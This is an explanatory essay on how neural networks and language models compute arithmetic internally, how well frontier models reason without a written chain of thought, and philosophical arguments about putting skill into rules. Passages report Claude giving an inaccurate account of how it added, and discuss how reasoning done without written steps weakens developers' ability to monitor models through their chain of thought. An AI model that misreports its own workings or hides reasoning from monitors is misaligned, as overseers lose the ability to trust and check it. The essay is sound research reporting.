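For A = 240° and B = 210°, the cosines are −0.5 and −0.87 and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, or three o'clock. The angles add up to 450°, which is the same point on the circle as 90° because a full turn is 360°, so the network never has to subtract 12.

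The network must still turn this point into an answer. It gives every possible answer a score, using the angle C that belongs to that answer:

score = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C = cos(A + B − C)

A cosine is highest when its angle is zero, so the answer whose angle equals A + B scores highest. In the example, three o'clock scores 1 and nine o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The trouble is that two o'clock and four o'clock score 0.87, which is nearly as good. With 113 numbers on the circle instead of 12, the neighbours of the right answer would score more than 0.998, and a tiny error could make one of them win. The network avoids this by using several circles at once. On each circle, the numbers go round at a different speed, called a frequency. If a, b and c are the two numbers and the possible answer, and n is the modulus, the total score is a weighted sum of terms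 of this form:

cos(w × (a + b − c)), where w = 360° × k ÷ n

Here k, the frequency, is the whole number of times the circle turns while the count goes round once. The table shows 8 + 7 worked out on the 12-hour clock, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 weighted equally.

| Possible answer | k = 1 (30° an hour) | k = 3 (90° an hour) | k = 5 (150° an hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
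| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

All three circles raise the score of the right answer, while their contributions to the other answers cancel out or lower the score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these give the right answer a score of 5 and each of its two neighbours a score of about −2.

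The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its errors much larger, while removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70 per cent. They also found that 433 of the network's 512 neurons closely followed a short formula with a single frequency. When they replaced all 433 with their formulas, accuracy did not change. So the parts they identified are necessary for the skill and enough to preserve it, which none of the studies of Leela established. The method can also be written in a few lines.

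### Three phases behind a sudden change

Nanda and colleagues showed that the network changed gradually, even though its accuracy on unseen sums jumped abruptly. They knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure how much it relied on them at earlier stages of training. They removed these frequencies from the output and measured the error on the training sums. If the network was answering from memory, this should make little difference.

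For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies harmed its performance more and more. The network was coming to rely on the general method even for sums it had already memorised, though its accuracy with the frequencies intact hardly changed on either training or unseen sums. It started to get unseen sums right only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as it lost the memorised answers.

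Surprisingly, in the middle phase the network already had most of the general method but still failed on new sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that what the network had memorised about the training sums added noise to its scores on new ones. This noise drowned out the general method until most of the memorised information was gone.

The network kept changing after it had already got the training sums right, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than adding angles on five circles, so the shrinking favours the general method. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar restraint. But Power and colleagues' network generalised in a long training run on division without weight decay, so it cannot be the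 only cause. They suggest that random variation in the training steps also helps.

A network can learn a general method without the long delay. When the training set includes enough of the table, accuracy on seen and unseen sums rises together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed the delay from arithmetic tasks and produced one in tasks with images, language and molecules. They attribute the delay to the size of the weights, because a network whose weights are too large can fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones.

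This network moved from cases to something very like a rule, the reverse of the path the Dreyfus brothers described in adult learners. But addition has an exact rule, and there may be no such rule for a network to find when it learns to judge quiet chess positions.

### Different methods for the same sums

Other networks learn to add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites Zhong and colleagues' finding that changing the training settings can lead to a qualitatively different method for modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions a 2023 discovery that networks without attention can do the task without using the trigonometric identities. The number of frequencies also varies. One-layer networks without attention have used every available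 frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

A researcher therefore cannot tell from correct answers alone how a network adds. Two networks could use different methods, just as two could draw the same skull with quite different internal parts. How much the methods differ depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. The 2025 paper argues that a single abstract algorithm covers them.

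Multiplication looked for some time like an exception to all this tidiness. Networks can learn it just as well as addition, but they appeared to use all the frequencies at once, and researchers took this as a sign of a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the disorder came from the way they had been looking. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

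| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can write both as powers of 3, add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is 5 more than 7. The network arranges the numbers in the order of their exponents and then adds, so multiplication becomes addition on a circle. When the researchers analysed its activity in that order, they again found a few clear frequencies. Othello-GPT's representation of the board had also looked complicated until researchers probed for the right concepts. A network may seem to have no separable parts only because nobody has found the right terms to describe them.

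*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

### A collection of heuristics in language models

These networks did only arithmetic, whereas a large language model learns it along with everything else in its training text, and its training does not particularly require an elegant method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four such models, including two sizes of Llama 3, as they answered prompts like "226 − 68 =" in a single pass. The prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers small enough for the model to process each one as a single symbol.

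The researchers patched one component at a time and found that the answer forms in the second half of the network. About 200 neurons in each layer of that half, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range.

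Suppose that three neurons respond to 226 − 68. One supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports answers from 140 to 165, and the third supports answers that end in 8. The numbers 148, 160 and 168 each get support from two neurons, but only 158 gets it from all three. No single neuron can do the subtraction, but together they pick out the right answer. The three neurons form a collection of heuristics, like the one in Othello-GPT.

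Nikankin and colleagues sorted the important neurons into types and classified 91 per cent of them. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts to which that type applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. Removing some of the neurons relevant to a particular prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of other important neurons. The 91 per cent figure is a little inflated, because the researchers defined the types by looking at the neurons, and a neuron needed only a 60 per cent overlap with a type to be counted in it.

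Adding up votes in this way worked poorly for the chess program CHUMP, but it works better for sums, because one clue does not change the meaning of another. For example, a clue that the answer must end in 8 holds whatever the size of the answer.

When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than when it got one right. For instance, a neuron meant for even numbers might stay inactive for some of them. The sums it got wrong had, if anything, more relevant neurons, so the mistakes were not due to a shortage of heuristics. Long addition doesn't have this problem because, carried out correctly, it works for every pair of numbers.

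The researchers also followed the training of one of the models, Pythia, using versions its developers had published from many stages. They found nothing like grokking. In the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, the heuristics already produced most of the correct answers, and the model slowly added more heuristics as training continued. It could have used a quite different method before then, but it was bad at arithmetic at the time.

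### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in autumn 2024, completes "36+59=". As in the later study of Leela, the Anthropic researchers replaced parts of the network with trained substitutes that used sparse features, then traced which features affected which others.

The model works on the sum along two main paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature specific to that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The pair feature works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, which the model has memorised, as most people have.

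Neither result is enough alone. But any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The model never needs to carry a one, because the estimate already uses both numbers in full. If this explanation is right, a bad estimate should produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten.

The effects of interfering with the features fit this description fairly well. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, though by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

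The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in many texts that do not look like sums. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus 1959, the year before the journal began, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model has to add an observation's length to its starting time. Each entry in the memorised table is narrow, but the model can apply it wherever a sum is needed, even when the text has no plus sign.

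Lindsey and colleagues stress that their method leaves a lot out. It gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successful cases. Even in those cases, the features reproduce the model's activity imperfectly. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), adds that working out how the model handles even a short prompt takes a person several hours.

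### August as the number 8

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found a tidier mechanism in another model, the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. When asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It represents the months on a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by turning that circle six places, which would be similar to what the small networks do.

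The evidence comes from patching, in which the researchers copied part of the model's activity from one run into another. When they copied the activity that carries the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activity from the August question into an ordinary addition, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never the name of a month. The model has most trouble converting the sum into a month. For questions it got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, patching often showed that it had found the right sum, in this case 30.

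The model adds these numbers on circles after all, but not on a circle of 12. Its circles go round once every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits ordinary decimal arithmetic. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by the company where several of the researchers work, goes through 6 + 8 one circle at a time:

| Circle | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | Sum on this circle |
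|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modulo 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Modulo 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The larger circles give the approximate size, and all the circles together indicate 14. The small circles help separate neighbouring numbers such as 14 and 15, which are less than four degrees apart on the circle of 100. When the researchers removed two neurons that respond to whether a sum is odd or even, the model's answers became more likely to be off by one.

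Most of the addition depends on 28 neurons in a single layer, 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, which fall into separate groups for the different circles. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons left accuracy at 86 per cent. This is good evidence of separability within this layer, but the experiment left the rest of the network unchanged. The account is also incomplete, because Feucht and colleagues had to push about ten times as hard as the natural activity to change the model's answer by moving it along the circles. They also did not study how the model converts 14 to February.

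Describing this model as having one method overlaps with describing it as having a collection of heuristics. For example, Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active for even sums a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would place it in the circle of 2. Nikankin and colleagues argued that such circles, which earlier work had found, were only part of a more complicated mechanism. They may still be right about the model as a whole, since they looked at four operations and half of its layers. For addition, though, the newer result favours something more unified than a loose collection, because the groups of neurons fit together into a system and the same groups are used for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

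Freeborn expects most networks to have what he calls a fractured understanding, made up of many fragments that each work in a limited area rather than a few general principles. The small network that added modulo 113 is a clear exception. Llama's addition is somewhere in between. It reuses one adding mechanism for several tasks and can usually name the right weekday, month or hour, but the researchers were surprised to find that it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

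### How the model says it added

The researchers at Anthropic also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. When the researchers traced the sum again within this conversation, they found the same two paths as before and nothing that matched the carrying Claude had described.

The description is partly correct, because the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But it presents the calculation as a series of steps, when the model worked along two paths at the same time, and it leaves out the rough estimate. Like Polanyi's cyclist, Claude performs just as well despite describing its own skill incorrectly.

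Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text is full of people explaining how to add, and nearly all of them describe carrying, so the model learned to give that explanation by learning to predict such text. It learned to add from examples in which the answer came straight after the problem, and gradient descent adjusted the weights in whatever direction made that answer more likely. Neither process rewarded the model for making its explanation match what its features were doing.

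Claude's addition can therefore be broken into parts, at least roughly, but Claude cannot state them. An outsider can describe the method in a couple of sentences, and each factor's importance does not depend on many others, as it would in chess judgement. A wrong or missing explanation from the performer is thus poor evidence that a skill is holistic. One exchange about one sum cannot show how often such explanations are wrong, and a different question might have drawn out a better one. Claude's account of carrying would also have been more accurate if it had written out the steps before answering, because it could then have used the written steps to work out the rest.

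## Language models that answer without writing out their steps

Language models can do sums like 36 + 59 in a single pass, but on harder problems they usually write out their steps first, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of a model looking for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. It tries 5 and 5, writes that their product is 25, then tries 3 and 7, which works.

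### Why writing the steps helps

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits, and it runs one pass through its layers for each new token. Within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose each layer can carry out one operation, and a calculation has 40 operations that each need the previous result. A model with 12 layers cannot finish the calculation in one pass. But if it writes down the result of the twelfth operation, that result becomes part of the input to the next pass, and the first layer can continue from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the written text, which serves as memory for intermediate results.

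The number of layers limits only operations that depend on one another's results. Multiplying 12 by 34 involves four one-digit products (2 × 4, 2 × 3, 1 × 4 and 1 × 3), and a single layer could compute all of them at once. A long calculation may therefore need far fewer layers than it has written steps.

### Deleting the steps a few at a time

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a way to train language models to answer without writing out their steps, and compared this to how people who know a method thoroughly often stop writing it out. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler and more effective way. They trained a model to write out long multiplication in full, deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples, trained it again, and repeated this until no working was left.

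For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360. The model writes each number backwards, starting with the units, because this makes the digits easier to predict. Deleting one token at a time gives these stages:

| Tokens deleted | Working the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At each stage, the model must produce the same answer with less of the reasoning written out, so gradient descent favours weights that compute the missing part internally.

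The main experiments used GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 12 layers and 117 million weights. The table shows how often it got the whole product right after three kinds of training:

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Writes all the steps | Never saw any steps | Steps gradually deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
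| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

With nine-digit numbers, the model that answered directly was 11 times faster than the one that wrote out every step. With 11-digit numbers, the model still had to write out some steps, but a version that did so got more than 70 per cent right.

The training was sensitive to small changes. Deleting 16 tokens after each round instead of eight made it fail. In one pair of runs that differed only in their random numbers, one model learned nine-digit multiplication and the other did not. Deleting the working from the end instead of the beginning also gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can work out the early steps while it processes the question, but has only a few positions in which to work out the late steps, which depend on the early ones.

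This network is the closest so far to the Dreyfus brothers' adult learner, because it starts with explicit instructions and later works without them. Chess networks also learn to do in one pass what once required a search, but they never carried out that search themselves.

The method helped less with school word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 51 per cent of them after gradual deletion, compared with 38 per cent when it was trained without any steps and 68 per cent when it wrote the steps out. Phi-3 improved only from 28 to 31 per cent, although it solved 74 per cent when it wrote them out. Multiplication is probably easier to absorb because every problem follows the same procedure, while each word problem needs its own series of steps.

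### What the network does instead of writing

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a network that had learned four-digit multiplication by gradual deletion. It had only two layers, with four attention heads in each, and got every test product right. An identical network trained on questions and answers alone got about 1 per cent right, and so did one with 12 layers. A shortage of layers was therefore not the problem. (GPT-2 Small reached 29 per cent without steps, but it had already learned from ordinary text and saw ten times as many multiplications.)

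The difficulty is easier to see when the calculation for 12 × 34 is set out in columns:

| Column | Digit products | Carried in | Total | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In long multiplication, each column's total includes the carry, so it depends on every column to its right. When both numbers have four digits, the units digit of the answer depends on the product of one pair of digits, but the thousands digit depends on the products of ten pairs.

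The network trained without steps quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that training got stuck in a state that no small change to the weights could improve. This may be because the network can do little better than guess a middle digit until it combines nearly all the products that digit depends on, so getting a few more of them right hardly reduces the error.

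In the network that succeeded, the first layer combines pairs of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their products at various positions in the text. When the second layer predicts a digit of the answer, it retrieves the relevant products from those positions. A simple probe could read the column totals much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. The successful network also arranges the ten digits in two rings of five, one for even digits and one for odd. These rings resemble the circles that Llama uses for addition.

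To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer network without showing it any written steps. They added a penalty to its training error whenever a simple readout of its activity gave the wrong column totals. This network got 99 per cent of the products right. So the network needed help to learn the intermediate results, but the help did not have to come from written steps.

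The network therefore still works in steps when it doesn't write them out. It computes digit products in one layer and combines them in the next. These steps differ somewhat from the ones it had learned to write. The written working multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second, then by the next digit, and kept a running total, whereas the trained network gathers the products that belong to each column of the answer.

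This account is incomplete. The evidence for it comes mostly from probes, the positions that the attention heads read from, and how the output changes when one digit of the question changes. Bai and colleagues did not report ablating a stored product to see whether the expected digits of the answer went wrong.

Other researchers have found different ways around the difficulty. According to Deng and colleagues, Shen and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps by mixing short multiplications with long ones. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to giving a transformer the digits in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights can multiply by repeating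 the same local operation. The failures of ordinary training therefore reflect the training and the layout more than a network's ability to learn multiplication.

### How much current models can do at once

GPT-2 Small learned to solve one kind of problem through special training. In their June 2026 paper *Think Fast*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measure what general models can do without writing out their steps, known as a chain of thought (CoT). They summarise the paper in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These measurements matter partly because developers read the written steps to check what a model is doing.

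Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. Prompts and restrictions on the output prevented the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. The researchers estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They already had measured times for some sets of questions and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates by the language model Claude Opus 4.7, which was given examples of measured times.

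From these times, they calculated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. They fitted a curve of this form:

log odds of success = slope × ln(time horizon ÷ human time)

When the human time equals the time horizon, the log odds are zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. The chance falls as the human time increases.

GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes when it answered without writing out its steps. Across models, this horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95 per cent confidence interval 167 to 691 days). An earlier study had found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models can write out their reasoning. Since GPT-4, most of the improvement has come from written reasoning.

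Claude's estimates of human times are an obvious weakness, but the trend was roughly the same when the researchers used only questions with measured times. They also measured difficulty without human times, by counting the fewest tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed to reach the right answer in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out its own reasoning, and that figure had doubled every 437 days. But some of the questions test factual recall, so the horizon partly measures what a model has memorised.

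Ward and colleagues projected a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has probably passed that already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 of the task sets and found that Astra got at least 98 per cent right on ten of them. Fitting a curve to estimate the horizon requires failures as well as successes, and there were too few long tasks for Astra to fail. Fitting the short-answer tasks alone gave an implausible horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary task sets, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour.

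This estimate depends heavily on the imaginary tasks, as a reader objected. Changing their number and length moves the middle estimate from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The researchers think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The curve is also very shallow. With a horizon of 18.7 minutes and a slope of 0.554, Astra would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person a minute and a half, and about a 34 per cent chance of completing one that takes an hour.

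A mathematics test had a similar result. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra, without writing out its steps, could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that take such a student about six minutes.

The scores on individual tasks do not depend on the imaginary ones:

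| Task, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Finding the rule behind coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| A harder version (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra had a different prompt, which told it to give its answer immediately, and this may account for part of the gain.

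### Questions with several links

Human time is a rough guide to how many dependent steps a task has. A person may spend half an hour on a problem because it has many parts, even if a network could work on most of them at the same time. Rohan Subramani tested Astra on questions whose parts have to come one after another. One starts with the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, and asks which element's atomic number matches the length of his surname. The model has to identify the inventor, count the letters and find the element. Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it:

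| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani put each question to each model 20 or 50 times, so the difference between 70 and 62 per cent may be due to chance. The general decline is consistent with Astra having to find each link in turn. Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Subramani made up many of the questions. But this is only indirect evidence of steps. Astra's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot look inside it for the name of the inventor, as Bai and colleagues looked for column totals. The decline also shows that a time horizon can be misleading, since Subramani thinks someone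 who knew the facts could answer even the longest version in under two minutes.

It is unclear how Astra handles more links than earlier models. Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would rule out the simplest explanation, a much deeper network. According to an unconfirmed news report, Astra uses *looping*, which means running the activity through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model, does this with its 22 layers, so each token goes through 44 rounds of processing.

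Subramani suggests that looping is especially useful for questions that depend on several linked facts. If a network retrieves facts mainly in its early layers, it may identify the inventor too late in the pass to look up anything else. A second run through the same layers would allow another lookup. Raschka doubts that looping accounts for much of Astra's improvement and attributes more of it to better training and data. OpenAI's own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), gives some support to both views. It found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help.

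### Meaningless text can help

Some models also answer better without written reasoning when filler text with no useful content follows the question. In the tests of Astra's time horizon, the filler was a count (1, 2, 3 and so on). Astra's score in competition mathematics, about 77 per cent without filler, rose by 2 percentage points with a count to 10, by nearly 10 points with a count to 100, and by about 12 with a count to 500. Counting to 1,000 brought no further gain. Filler does not help with everything, and on one test of strategy a count to 10 lowered the score by 14 points.

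The numbers contain no information about the problem, so they cannot be a chain of thought in the usual sense. But the model processes each number through all its layers and can draw on the question as it does so. The extra positions probably give it more room to work on separate parts of the problem at once and store the results, much as the multiplication network stored its digit products at positions in the text.

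Filler cannot lengthen a chain of dependent steps, because results still move only from earlier layers to later ones. When a model writes out its steps, each token carries a result back to the first layer, so the chain can continue. The gains from filler are therefore good evidence that a model can do useful calculation without putting any of it into words, but they do not show that it never needs to write out its steps.

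### Where written steps are still necessary

If a model could work out the whole solution before it wrote anything, its written steps would only be a report of that solution. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* on an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a smaller one that they had trained on the test tasks. As each model wrote its reasoning, the researchers used probes to try to predict the coming words, the length of the reasoning and the final answer.

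One task, called parity, asks whether a certain digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a list. The model goes through the list and counts. The whole list is in the question, so in principle the model could know the answer from the start. But the probe for the smaller model did no better than a coin toss until the count was finished:

| Digits still to count | Probability the probe gave the right answer |
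|---|---|
| 3 | 49% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 0 | 97% |

The probe's predictions also became less accurate for tokens further ahead. Its top five predictions included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few words of the reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply at once, so Xu and colleagues describe them as a rough impression, not the result of a finished plan. They were still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. When Qwen3-32B skipped it whenever the probe's confidence was very high, it answered 16 per cent of the common-sense questions and none of the parity questions directly, with almost no loss of accuracy over all the tasks.

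The failed probes are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that is about to write out its steps has little need to compute the answer beforehand. But when both models had to answer directly, they also did little better than chance at parity and at deciding whether a list of links connects two points. On these tasks, the models relied on the written steps to reach the answer.

Astra is much stronger than these models, but it also fails at some tasks without writing out its steps. It scored low on sudoku and KenKen, and it failed all 20 attempts when Subramani asked it to decode a message from a single worked example. In ordinary use, Astra still writes a chain of thought.

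The rule for parity fits in a sentence, and a child can follow it. Yet each digit's effect on the answer depends on all the others, since one more occurrence turns even into odd or odd into even. So a task can be very hard to do at a glance and still be easy to break into steps. In chess, by contrast, a network can often find a good move in one pass, even though nobody has written a short set of rules that chooses moves as well.

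## General arguments that trained skill cannot be put into rules

Someone may yet find a short set of rules for choosing chess moves. But several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that some skills cannot be put into rules at all, whatever researchers find inside particular networks.

### Knowing when a rule applies

Hubert Dreyfus directed his best-known argument at programs that follow hand-written rules. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, sets it out roughly like this:

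1. A rule helps only someone who can tell when it applies.
2. Whether it applies usually depends on the context.
3. A second rule can specify when to apply the first, but it will have exceptions that depend on the context too.
4. The same goes for a third rule, and so on without end, so something other than a rule must decide.

Brey's example is the word "hot", which can mean spicy or at a high temperature. A program might have a rule that "hot" means spicy in a text about peppery food. But a writer may call a Mexican dish hot because it has just come out of the oven, and a further rule for such cases would have exceptions too.

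The regress stops, however, at any rule that a machine can apply without judgement, such as one that only requires checking whether a square on a chessboard is empty. Language models can usually identify which sense of "hot" a writer means, although they run entirely on mechanical operations such as multiplication and addition. The regress therefore does not rule out a formal procedure that responds to context.

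The regress argument works better against rules written for people. "Attack a weakened king's side" helps only a reader who can recognise weakness. The writer can replace "weakened" with a description that a beginner could check, but the rule gets longer and may need many exceptions, so the regress becomes a question of how long the rule must be.

The largest attempt to write such rules by hand was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. It collected more than a million pieces of common sense, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. By 2001, according to Brey, it no longer looked likely to solve machine translation. This is good evidence that people cannot easily write down what they know about context, but it does not show that the list of what they know is endless.

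### What counts as the same kind of case

Neural networks do not need anyone to write the rules, and the Dreyfus brothers welcomed them for this reason. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, raised a different objection:

1. An intelligent network has to respond to a new case as it would to earlier cases of the same type.
2. The training examples do not settle what counts as the same type, because many different networks fit them equally well.
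3. The choice among these depends on such things as the network's design and its starting weights.
4. People agree about new cases because they have similar brains, needs and upbringings.
5. A network will therefore generalise as people do only if it shares "size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization with the human brain".

They illustrate this with a story they call a legend. The US army trained a network to tell pictures of woods with hidden tanks from pictures of the same woods without them. It did well on further pictures from the same two sets but failed completely on new ones. Someone then noticed that the pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows, and by that standard of similarity it had generalised perfectly.

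The brothers allowed that networks might master isolated fields like chess, where human needs and social behaviour matter little, so the success of chess networks does not refute this objection. But they thought that even in these fields a network would first need something like a beginner's concepts, because networks trained on the same cases might otherwise respond quite differently to new ones. AlphaZero started from random weights and did not need this preparation. Separate training runs led it to different replies in the Ruy Lopez, but the two replies are about equally good. The seven language models trained on Othello also ended up with similar representations of the board.

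Language models are a harder test, since using language well requires a sense of which differences matter to people. They have no bodies, and their design is very unlike the brain's. Rothschild (2026) recalls in *The New Associationism* that in 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers could still describe the successes of neural networks as mostly limited to pattern recognition. Networks now write poetry and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, so the conclusion in step 5 was much too strong. Training on vast amounts of human writing may give a network part of what the brothers called socialization.

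Steps 2 and 3 are still correct, and real networks do make mistakes like the one in the legend. In a column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes a commercially approved system for detecting skin cancer that could easily be misled by surgeons' ink marks beside harmless moles. KataGo's trouble with rings is similar, because it judges most groups of stones as people do but treats a ring as a different kind of case. Rothschild also notes that current systems learn from vastly more data than any person does and fail in ways that people do not.

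The objection was about whether networks could acquire human skills, but it also adds to what a set of rules would have to contain. A rulebook for recognising tanks would need to exclude shadows and every other accidental difference that people ignore without thinking.

### The expert systems that people built

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction. It can be condensed as follows:

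1. Suppose that a set of readable rules completely describes what a language model does.
2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. History shows that expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. The rules would therefore be weaker than the model they completely describe, which is impossible.
5. So no such set of rules exists.

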